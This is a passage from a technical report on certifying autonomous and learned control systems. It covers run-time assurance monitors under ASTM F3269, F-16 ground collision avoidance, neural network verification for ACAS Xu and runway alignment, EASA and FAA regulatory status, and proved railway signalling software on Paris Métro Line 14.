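The calculation also assumes that the fallback works at all. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's containment rules for drones (*COR*) cover largely the same issues. The buffer around the flight area must allow for probable single failures, the weather, the drone's performance and its behaviour when the containment system activates, and no single failure may take the drone outside it.

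A monitor of this kind is easy to verify but reduces the airspace the drone can use. In a square field 300 m across, a 75 m margin on every side leaves a square 150 m across, a quarter of the area. F3269 permits a threshold that changes during flight, so a drone that is moving slowly, or away from the boundary, could use more of the field. The monitor then also needs a trustworthy measurement of velocity.

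### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known run-time assurance system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. It protects against pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, typically after becoming disoriented or losing consciousness in a hard turn. The function it bounds is the pilot's control of the aircraft. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as the first worked example in F3269, although the F-16 system is older than the standard.

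*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up to recover. The system compares that path with stored terrain data and takes control when further delay would bring the path too close to the ground. The threshold for taking control therefore varies with the aircraft's speed, attitude and surroundings.

The US Air Force began fielding the system in 2014 and has credited it with saving at least ten pilots. These saves are good evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but estimating a failure rate would also require a count of the occasions when the system should have acted and did not.

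Pilots would not tolerate a system that took control during ordinary low flying. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines a nuisance as an unnecessary, untimely or interruptive intervention, and reports a consensus that a nuisance-free one is "timely and aggressive". A harder pull-up lets the system intervene later, by which time a pilot who was in control would already have pulled up. An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s loses roughly 140 m of height if it pulls out at five times normal gravity, but more than 500 m at twice normal gravity. Intervening later also leaves less room for error in the terrain data.

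*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists many of the requirements for Auto GCAS under the headings "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, start one manually and turn the system off. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at too high an angle of attack, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

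In F3269's terms, these are gaps in coverage. The designers accepted them because a recovery in those states could itself cause an accident, and because a pilot is there to fly the aircraft. A drone with a learned autopilot has nobody on board to take over in those states. The F-16's record therefore strongly supports the architecture where a reliable recovery manoeuvre exists, but is weaker evidence for using it to replace a pilot.

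### Shared sensors, repeated switching and missing fallbacks

If the autopilot and the monitor rely on the same GPS receiver, one fault can give both the wrong position. With a position error of 40 m instead of 5 m, the monitor would trigger when the drone was really 35 m from the boundary, and the drone would come down 35 m beyond it. As with the tank's level sensor, a consistency check could miss an error that builds up slowly, and the remedy is again a second source that works differently.

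*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration in which three monitors, based on GPS, a camera and inertial sensors, checked a neural network that steered an aircraft along a runway. The inertial monitor took its starting position from one of the other two, so the three were not wholly independent.

Control can also switch back and forth repeatedly between the two functions, which Nagarajan and colleagues call chattering. Suppose the fallback flies the drone back instead of ending the flight. The monitor returns control to the autopilot at 76 m from the boundary, the autopilot heads outwards again, and the cycle repeats. Nagarajan and colleagues leave the solution to the designers, who could return control only at a greater distance, such as 120 m, but would then lose more airspace. They could also never return control,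 but then every false alarm would end a flight. The 2017 edition added that repeated recoveries in one mission may show that the complex function isn't working properly.

Some newer designs avoid the abrupt handover. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports flights on the VISTA F-16, a research jet, with filters based on control barrier functions. These filters adjust a dangerous command only as far as safety requires, so the pilot or autopilot keeps most of the control. The safety guarantee depends on a mathematical model of how the aircraft responds.

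States from which no fallback can recover are harder to handle, because the monitor has to keep the aircraft from reaching them. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that its architecture never selects an action that violates the safety constraints. The proof assumes that the system starts in a set of states where the trusted layer can always find a safe action that keeps it in the set, and that the check on proposed actions is sound.

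The theorem covers one decision at a time. It applies again at the next step only if the constraints also reject any action that is harmless now but leads out of the set. The drone's 75 m threshold does this, because a position 40 m from the boundary is legal but too close for the drone to stop in time at 20 m/s. Designers can calculate such a set for a drone in an empty field, but doing so is much harder for an airliner a few metres above a runway, which cannot stop in mid-air.

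### Letting a monitor use untrusted outputs

Cofer raised a more basic doubt about whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned function. They can for a geofence, because the monitor only compares a position with a boundary. But a monitor that has to detect unexpected obstacles needs its own perception, and the kinds of perception that engineers can verify tend to be crude.

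Bansal and colleagues, who include Sha, the pioneer of Simplex, address this for driverless cars. They start from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, whose trusted layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner. Detection is guaranteed for an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. Since a distant obstacle has to be taller, the guarantee holds only up to the speed at which the car can still stop in time. The trusted layer also cannot tell one lane from another, so it brakes for an obstacle that the car would have passed safely.

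The new design lets the trusted layer use the untrusted network's lane detection. That layer brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores all other obstacles. Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards normally prohibit this use of unverified information. F3269 is a little more permissive, since its input manager can accept untrusted data after checking it.

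The rule for when the trusted layer may use an untrusted function depends on how faults spread. The trusted layer is meant to catch failures of the network's obstacle detector. It may use an untrusted function that neither feeds the detector nor receives anything from it, but not one that feeds the detector, because a single fault there could make both the detector and its monitor fail. Functions that come after the detector are left for future work.

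The proof guarantees safety when obstacle detection is the only thing that fails. When lane detection fails as well, the new design is worse than the old one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault by itself spoils the car's plan, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the trusted layer. The probability of a bad plan when both functions have failed is then

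- f₁ for Perception Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for the new design;
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no trusted layer.

If all three are 0.5, these come to 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. The designers reply that a car that can't find its lane is unsafe anyway, like a car without brakes. That is reasonable, but it makes the likelihood of a double failure important, and their definition of independence does not limit that likelihood. Two functions can count as independent even if they use the same camera and laser data, so one dirty sensor could disable both. The tests were in simulation, with stationary obstacles and no sensor failures.

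### Proving that the monitor's code is right

A monitor is also a program, so it can have bugs. NASA uses the Copilot language to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer describes the condition to watch for, such as "the measured distance to the boundary is below 75 m", and a compiler turns the description into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves that the C code does what the description specifies.

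The proof uses a form of induction called bisimulation. The tool first shows that the description and the C program start in matching states. It then shows that if their states match before a step and both receive the same input, they raise the same alarms with the same data and their states match afterwards. The two therefore agree at every step, however long the monitor runs. The tool repeats the proof for each monitor, which is much less work than proving the compiler correct for all possible monitors. The developers finished the project in just under a year.

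Testing uncovered several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe uses of memory. In one case, the C version of a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero, where the description gave 0. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown verified monitors on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The evidence for those flights included the proof and randomised tests for crashes and for time and memory use.

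These proofs have assumptions too. CopilotVerifier relies on a standard compiler, Clang, to translate the C code, and it checks the code at the lowest optimisation setting even if the drone will run a more heavily optimised version. It also assumes that the code that responds to an alarm does not overwrite the monitor's memory. If the engineer wrote 75 m but should have written 110 m, CopilotVerifier will still prove that the code triggers at 75 m. Scott and colleagues are still working on how to present the results convincingly to auditors.

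### Whether the FAA and EASA accept F3269

As of early December 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have accepted F3269 as a general means of compliance. In 2017 ASTM expected the standard to become "an acceptable, but not the only" means of compliance for drones. In the 2021 edition it was more cautious, hoping the standard would provide a way to accept functions that are hard to certify. Three of the five people who wrote the account of the 2021 edition worked for the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center. The FAA's representative contributed an example with a learning autopilot, but helping to draft a standard does not commit an authority to accepting it.

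The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), its current list of ASTM standards for small aeroplanes, took effect on 18 November 2026 and does not include F3269. The list is for traditional designs, so the omission does not amount to a refusal. For electric propulsion, the FAA lists a standard that it "does not universally accept" but that applicants may propose project by project. F3269 is not listed even on those terms. An applicant can still propose it, and the FAA could agree in a case-specific issue paper, which it usually keeps confidential.

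In Europe, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2024) cites F3309, on simplified safety assessment, but not F3269. EASA also excludes artificial intelligence from its means of compliance for medium-risk drones and asks for a separate demonstration. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA disagrees with the premise of F3269 and allows no reduction in a learned component's assurance level merely because the component is part of a larger system. EASA is still exploring runtime monitors as a means of compliance.

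EASA has been more willing to accept containment by itself. Drones that fly close to densely populated areas or airports need a system that keeps them out of unauthorised areas, unless they already have approval for high-risk environments. Since 2022, applicants who follow EASA's published method can declare that they comply instead of applying for a design verification report, according to sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for “enhanced containment” provisions* (2022). The declaration covers where the drone can go, but not how well the autopilot flies.

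When Cofer described F3269 in 2020, the goal was to persuade the FAA that a suitable monitor would let a manufacturer keep changing the complex function without recertifying the drone. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report that assessed run-time assurance among other methods, still recommends new standards and certification processes.

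A proposed American drone rule, Part 108, could open another route. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, it would replace case-by-case certification of drones that fly beyond their operator's sight with acceptance based on industry consensus standards. F3269 is such a standard, though the FAA would still have to choose it. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

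## Neural networks in aircraft: the proofs and monitors put to regulators

Monitoring a learned component does not lower the assurance level EASA requires for it, so a manufacturer that wants European approval for a neural network needs evidence about the network itself.

DO-178C is little help with neural networks because it expects code to trace back to requirements. A network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next, come from training rather than from a programmer, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Structural coverage doesn't help either, because the code that runs a network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition. A few tests can exercise all of it and reveal very little about how the network behaves. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adds that coverage cannot show whether there was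 enough training data.

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which moves the evidence to the data and to the behaviour of the trained network. The applicant defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the network has to work, and shows that the data represent it. In Cofer's summary of the draft industry process, the applicant then examines three things:

- generalisation, or how the network responds to inputs inside the domain that were not in its training data;
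- stability, or whether a small disturbance of the input can cause a large change in the output;
- robustness, or how the network responds near the edge of the domain.

Finally, engineers implement the network as ordinary software and show that the software keeps the properties they verified, much as DO-333 requires for proofs about source code.

### Ten properties of a collision avoidance network

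ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the drone is "clear of conflict" and need not turn. Its developers calculated the best advisory for a huge number of encounters in advance and stored the results in lookup tables. The tables take more than 2 GB of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables using less than 3 MB in total. Each network takes five numbers: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the "intruder"), and the speeds of both aircraft.

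*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tool for proving properties of these networks. Each of a network's 300 neurons passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we knew which of the two each neuron was doing, a computer could easily solve the network as a set of linear equations. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex tries both possibilities for a neuron only when it has to, and in practice most neurons don't require it.

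| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Held for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in similar conditions | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | Held for all |
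| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four versions) | 1 each | Held |
| The network never advises a strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Ran out of time |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

The 35 failures were acceptable because the networks have a bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so the fault lay in the property rather than the networks. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Both discoveries were useful, but the proofs had a weakness as certification evidence. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, so Katz and colleagues could not guarantee soundness, which DO-333 demands. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural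 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many verification algorithms still assume exact arithmetic, which no computer running a network uses.

None of the ten properties requires the drone to avoid a collision. Each describes a single advisory, whereas a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the advisories and the motion together. They started from every near collision, with the aircraft less than 500 ft (about 150 m) apart horizontally and no vertical separation, and worked backwards to see whether an encounter could begin normally and end there. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight.

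Bak and Tran usually found near collisions in less than a minute. In one, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the network turned the drone back into that path. They proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, provided the system rounds its inputs to a grid before running the network. But even 1,000 ft/s (about 305 m/s) is faster than an airliner cruises, and they found another near collision at 964 ft/s.

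Simulation could easily have missed some of these cases. An earlier evaluation used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size, and when the aircraft started at different heights, a batch contained 0.07 near collisions on average. But their batches sampled evenly from all speeds and positions, while the earlier evaluation followed the patterns of real traffic, so the two are not directly comparable as measures of risk in service.

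Proofs of the whole loop can succeed on simpler systems. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) verified two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. According to Bak and Tran, the horizontal system had smaller networks and one fixed speed for each aircraft, and the analysis still took 227 hours of processor time.

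### A lookup table for the network's mistakes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) argued in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that a few properties would never be enough for certification. The authorities had already recognised the lookup tables through a standard, so the team treated the tables as the requirements and set out to prove that the networks agreed with them.

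They divided the possible encounters into boxes, with the table's own entries at the corners. For each box b, they tried to prove

N(b) ⊆ T(b)

where N(b) is the set of advisories the network can give anywhere in the box, T(b) is the set the table allows there, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If the table gives "strong left" at every corner, the network must give "strong left" throughout the box. If the corners differ, any of their advisories counts as correct, so the requirement is looser exactly where the right advice is changing.

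An abstract interpretation tool checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes. Slower, more exact tools, including Reluplex, then ran for two days or more on the boxes it had left undecided. Wherever the proof failed, the team kept the relevant part of the original table. In flight, a check module looks up which box the drone is in and uses the table if the proof failed there, or the network otherwise. This runtime monitor is unusually strong because it has a complete list of the places where the network may be wrong.

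The proof covered 304,000 boxes, all with the two aircraft at the same height and at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 ft/s. Allowing the speeds to vary would produce 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. Damour and colleagues considered these speeds the worst case "most of the time", and an applicant would have to show that this assumption holds.

The German Aerospace Center has since tried a more direct method on Julian and Kochenderfer's simplified systems. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran the networks on every entry in the tables and stored each entry that a network got wrong. The networks were right for 99.65% of entries in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the stored corrections, the horizontal system took up about 5 MiB and the vertical one about 223 MiB.

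The combination is correct for every entry by construction, because a worse network only means a larger table of corrections. For inputs between entries, the system rounds to the nearest entry, so it has no proof over continuous regions like the one Damour and colleagues produced. Christensen and colleagues argue that the method would satisfy several of EASA's objectives for learned components, including the objective of setting a limit on generalisation error. This is their reading of EASA's guidance, not a decision by EASA.

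Both designs reproduce any mistakes in the table. They also need a table to begin with, and a network that only compresses an existing answer is an easy case for certification. Cofer similarly argues that machine learning isn't necessary in ACAS Xu but saves memory, and that engineers may therefore be able to show that the network has no unintended behaviour.

### A bearing's remaining life

EASA and Collins Aerospace reported in April 2023 on ForMuLA, their joint project on a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. No table lists the correct remaining life of every worn bearing. Maintenance staff use the network's estimate on the ground.

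Without a complete specification, the engineers proved partial ones. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned requirements such as stability and monotonicity into formulas. A simple stability property has the form

if every input in x′ is within δ of its value in x, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Here f is the network, x is a set of sensor readings, δ is the largest disturbance to allow for, and ε is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. An engineer might require that a 1% disturbance never change the estimate by more than ten hours. Monotonicity requires a quantity to move in only one direction, as wear does.

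Ideally, such a property would be true for every possible x, but Kirov and colleagues proved it only for the inputs within δ of their test points. These regions may cover most of the inputs the network will receive in service if the test points lie close together. Otherwise, the network's behavior between the regions is as unknown as it would be after ordinary testing. Kirov and colleagues did not calculate how well the local results approximate the global property, leaving that to future work.

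EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concluded that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, which correspond to key objectives in EASA's guidance on machine learning. It also concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger models. The report does not recommend particular methods, and its use case was forgiving of errors because the estimate is for maintenance on the ground. Even so, a regulator publicly supported the idea that a proof could count towards some of its objectives for a learned component.

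### From five numbers to a camera image

The usual objection to such evidence is that a proof about small regions of input establishes very little about a network that processes camera images. A network with five inputs and ten possible values for each has 100,000 combinations to check, whereas even a 128-pixel image with ten possible shades per pixel has 10¹²⁸.

The shape of the region matters even more than the number of combinations. A stability proof for a picture covers pictures in which each pixel is slightly lighter or darker. If the aircraft is half a metre further to the left, the edge of a painted line crosses into new pixels, and some change from nearly black to nearly white. This second picture is far outside the proved region, although it shows the same runway in ordinary use. Rain, shadows and tyre marks have a similar effect.

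Larger regions would not solve the problem, because they would soon include pictures with a different correct answer. The engineer wants to prove something like "for every picture of a runway, the estimated position is correct to within 1 m", but nobody can write "a picture of a runway" as a formula over pixels. For ACAS Xu, by contrast, "the intruder is directly ahead" can be written as a simple range of angles.

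Verification tools have become more powerful, but this obstacle remains. The benchmarks at the 2026 competition included large image classifiers, but a typical task for them covers one image and limits how much each pixel may change. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

Cofer describes a similar practical limit. Collins considered the highest assurance level feasible for networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, but "not images". For less critical functions, ordinary testing might be enough. Christensen and colleagues report that engineers have shown that machine learning is compatible with conventional development up to Level C, for tasks such as classifying runway signs.

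The objection holds for proofs that a vision network recognises what it sees, but local proofs can still support a stability objective and reveal images for which a small disturbance changes the network's answer. Engineers can also prove something about the rest of the aircraft, for example that it stays on the runway if the network's position error never exceeds 1 m. They then have to justify the 1 m assumption by testing and monitoring the network.

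### An argument for a Level A runway system

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what an applicant would have to show to certify a vision network whose failure could be catastrophic. The FAA funded and published their research, with a notice that it "does not constitute FAA policy". The system is hypothetical. After touchdown, three cameras each supply images to a network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and the angle between them. The flight management system compares the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

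The researchers, who work for GE companies, based their argument on the Overarching Properties. The FAA and NASA are considering these as an alternative means of compliance for software that existing standards do not suit. There are three:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
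- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Paul and colleagues write a separate argument for each property. The argument for intent rests on the premises that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that the training data suit the foreseeable operating conditions. The argument for correctness rests on how the developers trained the network and on tests with a second set of data, which they must keep separate from the training data because they might otherwise tune the network to pass the tests.

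Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can point to the unnecessary part of a network the way reviewers of ordinary software can look for code that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues therefore require the applicant to identify every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable result, and to write a requirement that deals with each one. These include wrong answers on normal images, errors they regard as unavoidable. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on having found all the failure conditions, which they concede in a footnote is hard to prove.

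The argument covers only the network and the filter in front of it. Under what the researchers call hybrid certification, other engineers certify the rest of the aircraft by existing standards such as DO-178C, or by the Overarching Properties if they prefer. The argument depends on the assumptions that the upstream equipment prepares pictures the same way in training, testing and flight, and that the downstream flight management system meets the requirements placed on it. As with the tank, someone else has to show that these assumptions hold.

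One such requirement, which acts as a runtime monitor, is that the flight management system must announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If the system ran at the training pictures' rate of one per second, an aircraft rolling at 50 m/s would cover 500 m before the announcement. The monitor also would not detect a failure if two networks gave the same wrong position, which is plausible if they were trained on the same pictures. The announcement does not steer the aircraft, and in one version of the system no human can take over. Paul and colleagues present the three-camera arrangement as a simple illustration, and a real design would need a much more careful arrangement.

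The test results show why the operating conditions matter. The tests used existing networks trained on flight-simulator pictures of a single runway. The figures below combine the squared errors in position and angle, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Tested in the morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
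| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions greatly reduces the error, but at night it is still four to six times as large as in the other conditions. The figures are averages that mix distance with angle, so they can't show whether the aircraft would ever leave the runway.

The network's original developers simplified its input pictures so that they could analyse it with a formal verification tool. They cropped each picture and reduced it to 128 by 256 greyscale pixels. They then divided it into 128 squares and kept only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each, which reduced 32,768 pixels to 128 numbers. A proof about the small network would not establish whether those numbers still describe the runway, for instance when a wet patch shines more brightly than the paint.

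### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

The filter in front of each network is an out-of-domain monitor, which is supposed to reject pictures unlike the training data. Paul and colleagues list among their open questions how to define "unlike" for inputs as complex as pictures.

A filter's detection rate depends heavily on which abnormal pictures the testers choose. Thick fog may be easy to detect, and an unfamiliar pattern of paint much harder. False alarms add up quickly as well. Suppose a filter checks ten pictures a second for 30 seconds after touchdown and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per landing would be

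1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the filter's errors were independent, waiting for ten rejections in a row would eliminate nearly all of these false alarms and delay real ones by a second. But successive pictures of a runway look alike, so a reflection that causes one wrong rejection may well cause ten in a row. An applicant would therefore need to measure false alarms per landing, not just per picture.

Even a perfect filter would not catch a wrong answer on a normal picture. Catching such an error requires an independent measurement of position, like the GPS and inertial monitors in the Collins runway demonstration. Cofer's list of methods for trustworthy machine learning therefore includes both out-of-domain monitors and run-time assurance based on ASTM F3269, alongside formal methods.

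### Where the rules stand

EASA has developed its guidance in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA asks in this issue for verification against requirements and for evidence that a network is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, including in unusual cases. EASA also acknowledges that the statistical bounds on generalisation error are typically too loose to be useful for large networks.

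Proposed Issue 03 was open for comment until 12 August 2026. EASA (2026) describes it as an extension to other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. Christensen and colleagues find that the objectives most relevant to their method carry over. The generalisation objective now has two parts, a limit argued in advance and a check on the trained network. Exhaustive checking against a table would meet only the second part.

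Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications would apply first to the areas of aviation that the Act names, and EASA intends the framework to be extendable to others.

The US FAA published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in August 2024. Paul and colleagues cite its principle of using existing standards where possible, which their hybrid approach follows. They also cite it on the difficulty of tracing requirements to parts of a network.

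The industry standard that might eventually do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software is also late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has been working on it since 2019, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the document as under development. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, shows it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Until the standard is published and the authorities recognise it, an applicant with a neural network has to negotiate the evidence case by case, as Airbus did when it first offered proofs in place of unit tests.

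## Driverless metros and railway signalling: proved software with conditions on its use

Paris Métro Line 14 opened in 1998 without drivers. The developers of its safety software had replaced unit tests with proofs. The software works out where each train is, sets how far and how fast it may travel, and brakes it when necessary. The developers wrote it with the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced in the early 1990s. Engineers using the B method turn a specification into code in small steps and prove each step correct, whereas Airbus proves finished code against a contract.

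### Refinement and proof obligations

Suppose a line consists of numbered blocks of track, and the software has to decide how far a train in block 3 may go. The abstract specification defines only which answers are acceptable, namely any block n, from 3 upwards, such that blocks 4 to n are all free. An engineer then refines it, which means replacing it with a more detailed version that gives only answers the earlier version allows. Here the refinement is a loop that starts with i = 3, adds 1 to i as long as the next block exists and is free, and then returns i.

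A proof obligation is a formula that must be true for such a step to be correct. A tool called Atelier B generates the obligations. The engineer helps by supplying an invariant, a statement that stays true each time round the loop, in this case "blocks 4 to i are all free". The main obligations are then:

- The invariant is true at the start. When i = 3 there are no blocks from 4 to 3, so there is nothing to check.
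- Each pass preserves it. If blocks 4 to i are free and the loop finds that block i + 1 is free, then blocks 4 to i + 1 are free.
- The final answer is acceptable. The invariant is exactly what the specification demands of n.
- The loop ends, because each pass leaves one block fewer to examine.

If the engineer had returned i + 1 by mistake, somebody would have to prove that block i + 1 is free. That proof doesn't exist, because the loop stops when the next block is occupied or the line ends. (Like the tank valve held shut forever, software that always answered 3 would satisfy this specification, so a better one would ask for the furthest acceptable block.)

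Refinement continues until the text contains only constructs that a translator can turn directly into a programming language, which for Line 14 was Ada. For this line and the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, give these figures:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | Over 115,000 | 183,000 |
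| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share needing manual proof | 8.1% | 3.3% |

On Line 14, people therefore had to guide the proof of about 2,250 obligations, and the tool proved the rest automatically. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the developers did no unit testing of the safety-critical components, only integration and whole-system tests. But in their own 1999 account, the developers say that proof also replaced the software integration tests.

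Siemens later used B for the Canarsie line in New York, where trains with and without the new equipment share the tracks. The Siemens team concluded that the development, including certification, cost less than conventional development. Most such reports come from the companies involved, and one of ter Beek's co-authors works for CLEARSY, the French company that develops Atelier B.

### The coded processor

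Like Airbus's unit proofs, the Line 14 proof covers only the source code. Airbus analysed the compiler's output before flight, whereas Line 14 uses a coded processor to check the software's execution while the trains run. This technique was already in use on the Paris suburban line RER A.

In simplified form, the processor stores every value x with a check number r, chosen so that x + r always leaves the same remainder after division by a fixed number A. This remainder is called the variable's signature. Suppose A is 97 and the signatures of x and y are 20 and 31. If x is 50, then r is 67, because 50 + 67 = 117 = 97 + 20. If y is 8, its check number is 23.

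To add x and y, the processor adds the values to get 58 and separately adds the check numbers to get 90. The sum 58 + 90 = 148 leaves a remainder of 51, which is 20 + 31. The remainder would be 51 for any x and y, so a tool can calculate it in advance from the source code, without knowing what values the train will encounter. Several faults would change it:

- If a memory fault turns 58 into 62, the remainder becomes 55.
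- If the compiler fetches the wrong variable in place of y, say one with signature 44, the remainder becomes 64.
- If the compiler subtracts instead of adding, the remainder becomes 86.

A value left over from the previous cycle would have the right signature, so the real code also includes a time stamp. An error goes undetected only if it shifts the sum by an exact multiple of A. A random error has about a 1 in 97 chance of doing this in this example, and real systems use a far larger A to make the chance tiny.

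A separate fail-safe device compares the signatures with the expected ones and withdraws the train's permission to move if they differ. The coded processor is thus a runtime monitor whose recovery function is to stop the train, which is simpler than anything available to aircraft designers.

The safety argument depends on both the proof and the coding. Suppose the programmer writes x − y where the design needs x + y. The tool calculates the signature for a subtraction, the processor subtracts, and the check passes on every cycle. The proof would expose this mistake, but it depends on the machine executing the program as written, and only the coding checks that. Both could miss a mistake in translating B into Ada, because the tool derives its signatures from the Ada. Line 14's developers relied on certified translators to prevent such mistakes.

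The track data are also outside both. If the data list block 5 as the next after block 3, the loop in the example will never check block 4, however careful the loop's proof. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, describes this problem on the San Juan metro, where Siemens had proved the control software under assumptions about the network's layout. Atelier B ran out of memory on about 80 of the properties the layout had to satisfy. The model checker ProB replaced it for this task, and in a first trial on deliberately corrupted data it found four errors where Siemens expected three. Ter Beek and colleagues report that railways worldwide now check such data formally as standard practice, in several cases with a second, independent tool to confirm the results.

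### How European rules pass conditions on

Three European standards govern the safety evidence for railway signalling. EN 50126 covers safety management, EN 50128 covers software development, and EN 50129 covers the approval of individual systems. EN 50128 ranks techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, note that it lists formal methods as "Highly Recommended" for software at SIL 4, the highest level. They are not compulsory, although ter Beek and colleagues at one point call them mandatory. A supplier may use other techniques but has to justify the choice. Under DO-178B, by contrast, Airbus had to justify using proof.

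EN 50129 requires a safety case, so railways have an argument-based regime on top of the lists of techniques. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes three types:

- A generic product safety case covers a reusable product, such as a computer that stores speed restrictions.
- A generic application safety case covers a set of products working together for one type of use.
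- A specific application safety case covers a single installation, both its design and its physical construction.

In a checklist for applicants, Ireland's railway regulator, CRR, accepted only application-specific safety cases in support of an authorisation. A supplier can therefore complete a product's safety case, including all its proofs, without having permission to run a train with that product.

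Safety-related application conditions connect these documents. Suppose a supplier sells a unit that measures a train's speed by counting wheel turns. The unit's safety case shows an error below 2%, provided the unit is set to the correct wheel diameter. The supplier cannot establish that it will be, because wheels wear and workshops replace them. If a workshop fits new 840 mm wheels and leaves the unit set to the old figure of 790 mm, the unit will register about 75 km/h when the train is travelling at 80 km/h.

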